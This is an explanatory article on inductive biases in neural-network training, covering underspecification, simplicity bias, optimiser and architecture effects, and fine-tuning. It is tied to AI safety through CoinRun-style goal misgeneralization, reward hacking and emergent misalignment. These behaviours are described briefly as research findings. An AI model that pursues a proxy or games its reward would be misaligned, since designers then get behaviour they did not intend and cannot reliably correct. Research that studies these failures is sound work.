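# Inductive biases of gradient-based training: which behaviours training reaches beyond its objective

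## What a training objective leaves undecided

The inductive bias of a training process is whatever makes it favour some solutions over others that meet its objective equally well. To train a neural network, developers choose an objective, a quantity such as prediction error or reward that training lowers or raises, and an automatic procedure searches for a model that does well on it. Usually many different models would do equally well. Which one training produces depends on the procedure, the network's design, the model that training starts from and sometimes the outputs that the model happens to try during training. This matters to AI safety because models that nobody can tell apart during training may behave differently in use.

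### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. It turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training can change. Once set, they determine the network's behaviour on every possible input, including those nobody has tried.

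The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. At each step a computer works out, for every parameter, how much a slight change would raise or lower the loss. This list of slopes is the gradient, and the update is simple:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

In practice, the computer estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, and the parameters start from random values. A number called the random seed determines the batches and the starting values, so two runs that differ only in their seed are identical apart from these random choices.

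Modern language models go through this process in stages. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage in which the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum conversations. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, people supply the inputs and the outputs they want, and the loss measures the gap between those outputs and the model's own.

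In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a score (the reward). Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely, without using correct answers. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Developers use reinforcement learning on game-playing agents that start from random parameters and on pretrained language models, where an action is a piece of text.

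### Agreement in training, disagreement elsewhere

A training objective scores behaviour only on the training inputs. Two settings of the parameters can therefore both do well in training but behave differently on new inputs. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects such as the parameters' starting values.

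AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to beginners, gives the example of someone who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines past the data. The fit is decent between the points, but further out the line keeps falling, although real energy levels go up and down. A procedure that drew waves could have passed through the same points and kept fluctuating, so the drawing procedure determines which pattern continues beyond the data.

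Models that score alike on fresh examples from the same source as their training data can still behave differently on other tests. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models performed similarly on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which each probe one aspect of behaviour. A mismatch between the training data and the real world alone would have harmed identically trained models in the same way, so the differences suggest that the data had left a choice open.

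When the random seed determines which solution training reaches, the outcome is partly luck, and training may not consistently favour any one solution. An inductive bias can influence the result when the objective leaves several solutions open, but the fact that they are open does not show that it did.

### The CoinRun agent

The best-known demonstration comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward.

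In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same actions and earned the same reward, and the agents learned something closer to "go right". The result held across several random seeds. This pattern, in which an agent's skill carries over to new situations but the intended goal does not, is usually called goal misgeneralization.

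"Goal" here describes a system's behaviour. As Shah and colleagues stress, it doesn't imply that the system represents a goal internally or wants to reach it. The same is true of "disposition", which means a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, including ones absent from training.

A raw success rate would have hidden the effect. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, which looks like partial success. But a crude policy that only moved and jumped rightwards collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's better avoidance of hazards could explain the small gap. In one level, that agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. The paper promotes its own proprietary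 remedy, but these figures are for the agent without it. Langosco and colleagues, using a different baseline, found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to it would, so the agents may have kept a weak tendency to seek the coin.

Even "go right" describes only part of the trained system. The agents had an actor, which picks moves, and a critic, which estimates the reward to come. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor continued through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been. The two components had trained on the same levels with the same reward but learned different proxies for the coin. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to different inductive biases.

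### Rewarded, left open, or mildly opposed

Unwanted behaviour after training can arise in three ways that people often confuse. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI systems, attributes what training produces partly to selection and partly to implicit priors. In selection, a pattern spreads through the model because the behaviour it causes does well in training. Implicit priors make some patterns more likely than others before their consequences are taken into account. The three cases differ in how much selection and priors each contribute.

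In one case the objective itself rewards the unwanted behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. Ink predicted the diagnosis, so the best-scoring model on those data had to use it. Selection for a high score explains this result without a special bias. Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by a route its designers did not intend, is another example. Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralization by checking the score. A model with a badly specified reward scores well while misbehaving, whereas the CoinRun agent scored poorly once the coin had moved.

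In other cases, different behaviours satisfy the objective equally well, and inductive bias determines which one the agent learns. This happens in CoinRun when the coin is always at the end, and in a maze where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. Training had rewarded following colour and following shape equally. The researchers expect a proxy learned in place of the intended goal to use simpler features than that goal, or to come up more often. Their keys-and-chests game fits the second idea. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, but in training keys were scarce and every one was useful. When there were more keys than chests, it went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening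 the last chest.

Finally, the objective may mildly oppose the behaviour and the bias may still prevail. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how much opposition is needed to overcome the bias. They built three grid mazes, each with a true goal and a proxy goal that usually calls for the same moves. They then varied the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different moves, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Under ordinary training, agents in two of the mazes kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of levels were of this kind. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this. A small share was also enough in CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues largely corrected their agents' behaviour by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels.

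A proxy can survive training even if it diverges from the goal on some training levels. Let the reward on each level range from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of levels on which the two diverge. A policy that follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops short of the optimum by some margin ε, and if α is no larger than ε, the proxy policy falls within that margin. This result shows only that training may end at the proxy policy, and whether it does depends on the inductive bias.

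Abdel Sadek and colleagues also replaced the fixed mix of levels with an adversary, a procedure that looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and trains the agent on those. In the maze with cheese in the corner, agents trained this way learned the true goal even when only 1% of the underlying levels contradicted the proxy. But in keys and chests, one version that had to estimate the best possible score from experience did worse than ordinary training.

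There is a theoretical reason to expect such cases even when the data single out the intended solution. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, take it from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks. Suppose one solution is simple and slightly inaccurate, and another is complex and accurate. Let Δλ be the difference in complexity, Δℓ the difference in average loss and n the number of examples. Leaving out smaller terms, Bayesian inference prefers the simple solution as long as

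n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ

With an invented complexity gap of 10 and a loss gap of 0.01, the preference switches from the simpler solution to the more complex one at about 9,100 examples. This result applies to Bayesian inference, not gradient descent, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to an experiment with small networks in which gradient descent approached the simpler solution first and moved to the more complex one later, much as the formula would predict.

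### Stable core and exploratory search

Where a bias comes from depends partly on the kind of training. The two features that matter most are a stable core, the part of a learning system that changes little while training adjusts behaviour, and exploratory search, which produces varied candidates and strengthens those that work. Biologists find a similar pairing in organisms, whose cells conserve some processes while other things vary.

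In a language model, the structure learned in pretraining is the natural candidate for a stable core. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features, usually still work after fine-tuning if they were built on the pretrained model, and that the features still represent similar concepts. This is good evidence that many of the model's concepts survive, but it does not show how far they control what fine-tuning can do. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that researchers still understand little about how fine-tuning changes a model's internals. They also note that further training easily undoes safety fine-tuning, as one would expect if the changes were shallow.

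Exploratory search is part of reinforcement learning. The model learns from data its own actions produce, so a behaviour it never tries cannot earn a reward.

| Kind of training | Stable core from earlier training | Exploratory search |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from random parameters | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning from random parameters, as in CoinRun | No | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning of a pretrained model | Yes | No |
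| Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model | Yes | Yes |

In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are provided from the start, and the gradient gives the direction of each step. This may look like a search too, since gradient descent moves through the space of possible parameters, but it doesn't involve sampling alternative outputs and comparing them.

### When an outcome counts as evidence of a bias

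It is easy to name a bias after the event. Whatever training produces, someone can say that training favoured it. A claim of this kind needs to pass a stricter test:

- More than one solution is known to exist, ideally because researchers have trained a model that meets the same objective and behaves differently.
- Training repeatedly lands on the same solution, across random seeds at least.
- Changing the supposed bias, while the objective stays as it was, changes the outcome.

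The CoinRun evidence is strong on the first two points. The agents that saw a few randomly placed coins show that the same kind of network can learn to go for the coin, a policy that also works when the coin is at the end. The preference for going right recurred across seeds. The evidence is weaker on the last point. Random coins and adversarial levels both changed what the agents trained on, and so changed what the objective scored. They show that more opposition in training can overcome the bias, but not what the bias consists of. The difference between actor and critic comes closer to showing this, but the two components have different jobs.

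*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* makes a cleaner comparison, using a task that fits either a counting rule or a hierarchical one. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training inputs.) With brackets, a counting rule would check that there are as many closing as opening ones, and a hierarchical rule that they nest properly. LSTMs, an older network design that reads a sequence item by item, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, learned different rules depending on the random seed and the training settings, so a single run would have been a poor guide to what training favours. The network's design therefore makes a difference even when the task stays the same, and the LSTMs' tendency to learn the hierarchical rule is a good candidate for a real inductive bias.

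The same standard applies to claims about language models. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow domain. It is evidence of a bias only if the model could have fitted those examples just as well while staying harmless outside that domain.

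## Why training tends to find simple solutions

Modern neural networks usually have far more parameters than training examples, so an enormous number of functions would fit those examples, and most would be useless on anything new. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues gave photographs random labels and found that networks could still memorise them with only moderately more computing. When the labels are correct, the same kind of network finds a function that also works on new photographs, although it could have just memorised the training examples. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) starts from the puzzle of why this happens.

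No learner can make useful predictions without some bias of this sort. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show why with a puzzle in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. A function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. Three of its values are known: f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess that f(0) = 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three values, and equal numbers of them give each possible answer for f(0). One is the cubic x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken modulo 19, which gives f(0) = 9. Both f(x) = x and the cubic fit the data equally well, so a preference for f(x) = x has to come from the learner.

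Researchers have two main explanations for why neural networks tend to learn simple functions. The first is the path of training. Gradient descent reaches some solutions before others because of where it starts and how it moves. The second is volume, meaning that far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones, so almost any search would end at a simple one. Researchers can test these explanations by changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, while keeping the network the same. The solution should change if the path matters most, but stay much the same if volume does.

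### Where gradient descent stops

A model with only two weights is enough to show the effect of the path. It predicts w1 + 2·w2, and the one training example has the target 5. Every pair of weights on the line w1 + 2·w2 = 5 fits perfectly. With squared error as the loss, the gradient is

2 × (w1 + 2·w2 − 5) × (1, 2)

The gradient is a multiple of (1, 2) whatever the error, so each update changes w2 by twice as much as w1. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.05, the first update moves the weights to (0.5, 1) and the second to (0.75, 1.5). Each update halves the remaining error, so the weights approach (1, 2).

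The solution (1, 2) has the smallest weights of all the perfect solutions, measured by the sum of their squares. Training reaches it because the weights start at zero and move only along the gradient, even though the loss has no term that rewards small weights. The same procedure starting from (3, 0) ends at (3.4, 0.8), the solution nearest to that starting point but not the smallest overall. The two models' predictions can differ on new inputs. If the training example had the features 1 and 2, the first model predicts 1 for a new input with the features 1 and 0, and the second predicts 3.4.

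Changing the update rule also changes where training ends. If the optimiser uses only the sign of each slope and moves both weights by the same amount, then from (0, 0) it ends at (5/3, 5/3), where the larger weight is as small as it can be. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Bernstein and Newhouse that generalises this point by treating different optimisers as gradient descent under different measures of size.

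The same reasoning may help explain why very large networks generalise well. As Pascanu and colleagues describe the argument, a larger network has many more minima (points where no small change to the weights lowers the loss), so gradient descent is more likely to find one near its starting point. If the starting weights are close to zero, the final weights will be small too. An algorithm that made large jumps through parameter space would lose this advantage. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so it should favour solutions close to the pretrained model.

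In some classification problems, gradient descent converges to the same solution from any starting point. Soudry and colleagues proved this in 2018 for a linear model that separates two classes of points with a straight boundary. Suppose the loss on each point is e^(−m), where the margin m is the point's distance from the boundary, positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side, multiplied by the length of the weight vector. Once the model classifies every point correctly, scaling up its weights lowers the loss without moving the boundary, so the loss can approach zero with any separating boundary. But gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest points.

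This happens because points near the boundary come to dominate the gradient. If one point is at distance 1 from the boundary and another is at distance 2, the nearer point's loss is about 2.7 times as large when the weight vector has length 1, and about 22,000 times as large when it has length 10. In the long run, only the nearest points affect the boundary's direction, and the starting weights become negligible compared with what training has added. Versions of the result hold for some deep networks. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, may reach a different boundary, and the one they reach can depend on the starting weights and step size.

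Deep networks also learn some things earlier than others. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) restate a known result about two-layer linear networks that start from very small weights. Gradient descent learns the main patterns linking inputs to outputs one at a time, strongest first. The time needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its strength, so a pattern a tenth as strong takes ten times as long. The rank of the solution, which is the number of independent patterns in it, increases by one at a time, so stopping training early gives a low-rank solution.

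Nonlinear networks show a related tendency, called spectral bias, to fit the smooth, slowly varying parts of a function (its low frequencies) before the rapidly varying ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which small language models similarly learned first which word tends to follow which, then longer word sequences, and only later structures such as nested parentheses.

### Noise, step size and flat regions

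Each random batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the parameters jitter even near a minimum. This noise can push them out of a narrow minimum more easily than a broad one.

The step size has a similar effect. Near a minimum with curvature h, an update with step size η multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηh. If ηh is above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, and gradient descent can't settle there. Larger steps therefore rule out sharper minima.

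Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima should generalise better, because their weights need less precision and so have a shorter description. Pascanu and colleagues report that networks trained on random batches tend to generalise better than those trained on all the data at once. The idea that flat minima generalise better led researchers to build optimisers that seek flat regions.

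But flatness depends partly on how one writes the parameters. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) credits this objection to Dinh and colleagues. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a·b, and the right value of a·b is 1. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical outputs on every input. With squared error on an input of 1, the greatest curvature of the loss is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1).

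Flatness can therefore affect where training stops, but raw curvature can't explain why a function generalises, since the same function can have both a flat minimum and a sharp one. More careful measures of flatness explain generalisation better. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wu and colleagues used added "attack" data to push a network's test error from a few percent to nearly 100%, and the error closely followed a more robust measure of flatness. This doesn't explain why some functions have so much more room around them in parameter space than others.

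### How many settings give each function

By 2018, several results suggested that the optimiser's path was not the main source of generalisation. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite experiments in which gradient descent without batch noise came within a few percentage points of the noisy version. Some networks generalised well even when researchers trained them without gradients. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain generalisation by the uneven way parameter settings map to functions.

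A single artificial unit illustrates how random settings can favour simple functions. The unit has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 1 for yes or 0 for no, and it outputs yes when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + c is above zero. If w1, w2 and c can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. Twelve of them give "always no" and four give "always yes". The other 11 each give a different function, such as "yes only if both inputs are yes". A setting drawn at random is 12 times as likely to give "always no" as "yes only if both inputs are yes".

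For larger networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of description length. Let P(f) be the probability that randomly drawn parameters produce the function f. Then

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

K(f) estimates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the upper bound on the probability of f, so 20 extra bits lower it by a factor of about a million. The bound applies to simple maps that send many inputs to the same output, and it also fits how RNA sequences fold into shapes. It gives the form a bias would take but does not prove that a given network has a strong one, so the size of the effect has to be measured.

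Valle Pérez and colleagues measured how often random parameters produce each possible function in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, more than 10^38. The team drew parameters at random up to ten billion times. A curve fitted to the resulting frequencies suggests that the functions' probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The functions that appeared often all had low complexity, judged by how far a compression method could shorten the list of their outputs. Drawing the parameters from other distributions made little difference. A larger image network, tested on a sample of 1,000 photographs, showed a similar relation between probability and complexity.

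The claim that training favours simple solutions is meaningful only if researchers choose the measure of simplicity independently of the result. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any set of preferences can pass as a preference for simplicity, since one can always invent a language that gives the favoured functions the shortest descriptions. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked several standard measures and found that they broadly agreed, though not completely. Researchers do not yet know which of them best captures the regularities of real data.

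### When the simple solution fits slightly worse

Singular learning theory extends the volume argument to solutions that fit the data unequally well. It covers Bayesian inference, which starts from a probability for every parameter setting and reweights each one according to how well it explains the data. For the region around one solution, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a formula with two main terms. The total is known as the free energy:

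free energy ≈ n × ℓ + λ × log n

Here n is the number of examples, ℓ the average loss and λ the complexity of the solution. The region with the lower free energy is more probable. A difference of 10 in free energy makes it e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as the other.

λ describes how quickly the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as one demands a better fit. Suppose the loss is w² for a single weight w. The settings with a loss below 0.0001 form an interval 0.02 wide. If the loss is w⁴, the interval is 0.2 wide, ten times as much room, and λ is half as large. Rescaling the weight changes both widths but not the rate at which they shrink, so λ avoids the objection that Dinh and colleagues made to flatness.

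The threshold for switching between a simple and a complex solution is the number of training examples at which their free energies are equal. In an earlier illustration, this was about 9,100. The table keeps that illustration's invented gaps in loss and complexity. The simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a complexity of 10, and the complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a complexity of 20.

| Examples | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution | More probable |
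|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 179 | 238 | Simple |
| 9,100 | 1,092 | 1,092 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,230 | Complex |

The penalty for a poor fit grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of that amount. As data increases, the preference therefore switches from simpler solutions to more complex ones that fit better.

Like the formula, the counting argument describes a distribution over parameters, not gradient descent. Experiments are needed to test whether training ends at the settings that have high probability under such distributions.

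### Comparing training with random draws

In the most direct large test, Mingard and colleagues asked whether gradient descent finds the same functions as random sampling, and with the same frequencies. Random sampling here means drawing a network's parameters at random over and over and keeping only the draws that fit the training data perfectly, which would produce some functions more often than others.

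One experiment trained a network to classify images of handwritten digits as odd or even, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same answers on all 100 test images, so there were about 1.3 × 10^30 possible functions. The experiment repeated the training a million times from new random starts, stopped each run once the network classified every training image correctly, and counted the functions it reached.

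They could not sample random networks directly, because almost none would fit 10,000 images, so they used a Gaussian process instead. This statistical model matches randomly drawn networks exactly when the layers are infinitely wide, and closely when the layers are wide but finite.

The two methods, training and simulation, agreed well. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in each. Each function's frequency under one method was typically within a factor of ten of its frequency under the other, even though the average function had a probability of only about 10^−30. The functions found by both methods made up 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the simulated draws. Trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the simulated ones 1.61%.

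Similar correlations appeared with Adam and three other optimisers, and with other network designs on photographs of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements of the upper atmosphere. Changing the batch size shifted the frequencies, but changing the step size could compensate. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from how parameters map to functions, and that the optimiser makes smaller adjustments.

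Chiang and colleagues later replaced the optimiser with random guessing, drawing parameters until a network fitted its training data. They argued that generalisation does not require the implicit bias of gradient descent. The method can work only on very small training sets, because each added example makes a random guess less likely to fit them all.

These experiments give good evidence that volume explains much of the ordinary generalisation of small networks. They are weaker evidence about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, because the 100 test images came from the same source as the training images. Two networks that counted as the same function on those images might disagree elsewhere, as the models of D'Amour and colleagues did on stress tests. The agreement was also incomplete on the digits themselves, where the tangent kernel, which idealises gradient descent in infinitely wide networks,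 missed functions that made up about a third of the real training outcomes.

### Optimisers that find different solutions

Work since 2025 has paid more attention to the optimiser's effects. Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of the digit task in turn, each with its pixels shuffled differently. They compared plain gradient descent, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Shampoo, which also accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradient of another. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks. Their internal activity also had a lower effective rank, even when all three methods started from the same weights. Pascanu and colleagues present this as an illustration of their position, not a finished method.

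The evidence on Muon is more detailed. Muon is a fast optimiser that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, among others, have adopted for training large language models. It treats the update to each weight matrix as a sum of independent directions and makes them all roughly the same size, so a weak pattern in the data gets about as large an update as a strong one. Dragutinović and colleagues show that when a simplified version of Muon trains the two-layer linear network, all the patterns grow at the same rate from the start. The weak ones finish first because they have less far to go, and rank no longer grows step by step. They also prove a similar result for a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that lets transformers combine information from different positions in a text. Gradient descent trains the attention components, called heads, one at a time, while simplified Muon trains them all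 together.

The choice of optimizer can affect whether a network learns a rule that generalizes. One task has seven kinds of input, each representing the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and seven kinds of output. The network has to turn each number into the right output pattern. The same rule applies to all 49 combinations of input and output, but only 14 appear in training. Networks trained with gradient descent learned the shared rule and applied it to the other 35. Those trained with simplified Muon fitted the training combinations perfectly but failed on the rest. The shared layer had an approximate rank of 4 in the gradient-descent network, matching the four numbers, and a much higher rank in the Muon network.

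The difference also appeared with the full Muon optimiser and a small transformer. Dragutinović and colleagues trained the transformer to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested it on steps of −2. When trained with gradient descent, it did nearly as well on these as on steps of 2, but it did poorly when trained with Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Liu and colleagues in which the language model GPT-2 memorised more with Muon than with Adam or gradient descent.

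These results seem to conflict with those of Mingard and colleagues, but the experiments differ in two ways. None of the optimisers in the earlier study evened out whole weight matrices as Muon does. More importantly, the earlier study compared networks on familiar kinds of image, while the Muon study looked for differences on combinations that training had left out. Plausibly, volume narrows the choice to functions that generalise to familiar kinds of input, but the optimiser can still determine which of these training finds when they differ only on unfamiliar inputs. No experiment has yet tested this directly by comparing networks trained with Muon and randomly drawn networks on the same unfamiliar inputs.

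Scale is another limitation. Dragutinović and colleagues used small networks and tasks they had designed to have a hidden shared rule. They note that training large models with plain gradient descent becomes unstable and that nobody yet knows how to make it work, so developers can't simply switch back to it.

### When the simple solution is the wrong one

A simplicity bias helps only if the intended solution is simpler, by the relevant measure, than the alternatives. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their small network on complex target functions, it generalised poorly. Complex functions far outnumber simple ones, so the network's success on real data depends on the real world being fairly regular.

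Training can also go wrong when a misleading feature is easier to learn than the right one. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this by adding a bright pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, in a different place for each digit. During training, the network could identify the digit from either its shape or the pixel's position. They then moved the pixel to the place for another digit, so that the shape and the pixel indicated different answers. The network relied more on the shape when trained with gradient descent and more on the pixel when trained with Muon.

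Gradient descent did better here because the shape was the stronger pattern at that brightness. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon began to do better, because gradient descent concentrated on the pixel while Muon kept learning both features at once. Earlier studies had found that the simplicity bias of gradient descent made misleading features a bigger problem. The brightness experiment suggests that this depends on which feature is stronger in the data, and a developer often won't know that in advance.

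Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues extend the worry to human values. A model may need to represent many exceptions and subtle moral distinctions to follow those values closely, and a rough rule that gives the right answer in most training cases could be much simpler. They add that pruning and quantisation, which shrink a finished model by removing weights or storing them less precisely, also trade accuracy for simplicity and could make the problem worse. They argue by analogy from smaller systems and offer no experiment on values.

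### The network's design

If the bias comes largely from the way parameters map to functions, changing the network's design should change what it learns. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, tested this by changing only a transformer's nonlinear operations, replacing the standard ones with adjustable curves. They tuned the curves for a particular task on held-out data, froze them, and then trained new models from scratch in the usual way.

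Small changes had large effects on simple algorithmic tasks. The altered transformers learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast as the standard transformer, and they also generalised better on nested arithmetic. But the improvements rarely carried over to other tasks, where the altered designs often did worse than the standard one. The gains on ordinary language and computer code were smaller but transferred better. Teney and colleagues conclude that the standard design suits language better than code and is poorly suited to algorithms. These results are fairly direct evidence of an inductive bias, because the final training used the same objective and the same kind of data for both designs.

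Copying a sequence is a clear example of the mismatch. Standard transformers trained on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols failed completely on longer ones. A known alternative way of encoding positions helped, and tuning the nonlinear operations helped further, but neither solved the problem. The tuning also used sequences of up to 15 symbols, so the improved design benefited from some information about longer inputs.

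Other designs can extrapolate much further. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to operate on a grid of symbols that can grow without limit. At each step, a network reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves. The networks learned by imitating a hand-written program, from training data that included what the program read and did but not its internal state.

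One network with 4,335 parameters learned to run other programs written on the grid. It trained on 75 recordings, covering five programs and inputs of at most 5 symbols. It then handled inputs of 500 symbols, the longest tested, on ten tasks, five of which used programs that were not in its training data. The longest test run required more than 15 million correct actions in a row. In separate experiments, networks trained to add numbers of up to 3 digits could add numbers of 5,000 digits.

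The training data did not force this result, because other programs fit it equally well. Papazov and colleagues built rival programs for binary addition and multiplication that match every possible training example but stop too early on longer inputs. Some of the networks they trained were large enough to represent these rivals, yet in each of the two sets of experiments with these larger networks, five of the six configurations passed the longest tests. The correct programs were also smaller than the rivals, with 11 internal states against 14 for addition and 32 against 38 for multiplication. A preference for simple solutions would explain the outcome, but the experiment doesn't show whether that preference came from the optimiser's path or from the volume of parameter space that simple solutions occupy, and Papazov and colleagues leave the question open.

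The comparison with transformers also does not isolate the effect of design. The networks on the grid received step-by-step demonstrations, whereas the transformers in the copying task saw only finished sequences. The grid also gave the smaller networks external memory. Their success varied with the schedule for changing the step size, and one version of the design could not fit even small training sets for decimal arithmetic.

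### How much the random seed matters

The effect of the seed varies greatly between tasks. On handwritten digits, Mingard and colleagues found that 90% of a million runs produced one of a few tens of functions, all with low error. Different seeds gave slightly different networks, but most performed about equally well on ordinary images.

Teney and colleagues trained each model on algorithmic tasks with six seeds and found that, on some tasks, standard transformers varied hugely between seeds in both accuracy and learning speed. Designs tuned to those tasks removed most of this variation, even though the data still allowed just as many solutions. Teney and colleagues therefore take large differences between seeds as a sign that the network's biases fit the task poorly. If they are right, comparing several seeds can reveal that a design isn't strongly biased toward any of the available solutions.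 Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence of a good fit, because a strong bias can lead every run to the same wrong solution, as it did when the CoinRun agents kept running to the right.

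## How a pretrained model changes more easily in some directions than others

Fine-tuning can adjust more than a hundred million parameters on a couple of dozen examples, and the model still usually works on new inputs. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) set out to explain why such models don't just memorise the examples. Much of the answer is that fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, whose values determine how strongly any further change would affect the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining and usually moves the weights only a little. Most of what the model learned in pretraining therefore stays in place, which makes some new behaviours easy to reach and others hard.

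### What a training step does to other inputs

Let f(x) be the model's output on an input x, taken as a single number such as the score of one possible next word. Let g(x) be the list of slopes that tell how f(x) would change if each parameter rose slightly. Suppose the next training step uses a different input, x′. The error signal e is the rate at which the loss on x′ would rise if the output on x′ rose. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is e × g(x′), so with step size η the update is

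change in parameters = −η × e × g(x′)

If the step is small, the output on x changes by roughly g(x) times this update, multiplying matching entries and adding them up:

change in f(x) ≈ −η × e × K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

K is the tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is large when the same parameters affect both outputs in the same way, and zero when the two lists of slopes are orthogonal.

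We can check this with the earlier two-weight model. Its training input had the features 1 and 2, and its first update moved the weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1). The kernel is 5 between the training input and itself, and 1 between the training input and a new input with the features 1 and 0. The output rises from 0 to 2.5 on the training input and from 0 to 0.5 on the new input, which matches the five-to-one ratio the kernel predicts. The slopes never change in that linear model, but in a neural network they depend on the current weights, so pretraining strongly influences which inputs affect each other.

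The same calculation applies to whole behaviours. Suppose one loss measures how far a model is from writing formally and another measures how far it is from giving cautious advice. In a model with two parameters, let the gradients of these losses be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A step of (−1, 0) lowers the first loss by 1 and the second by 0.6, even though training targeted only the first. If the second gradient were (−0.6, 0.8), the same step would raise the second loss by 0.6.

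The two behaviours are still separable, since a step of (−1, 0.75) lowers the first loss by one unit and leaves the second unchanged. But that step is 25% longer, and nothing in gradient descent favours it unless the objective also covers the second behaviour. Such overlaps could let narrow training have broad effects, as in emergent misalignment. One could tabulate them for many behaviours, much as biologists do for heritable traits in the G-matrix.

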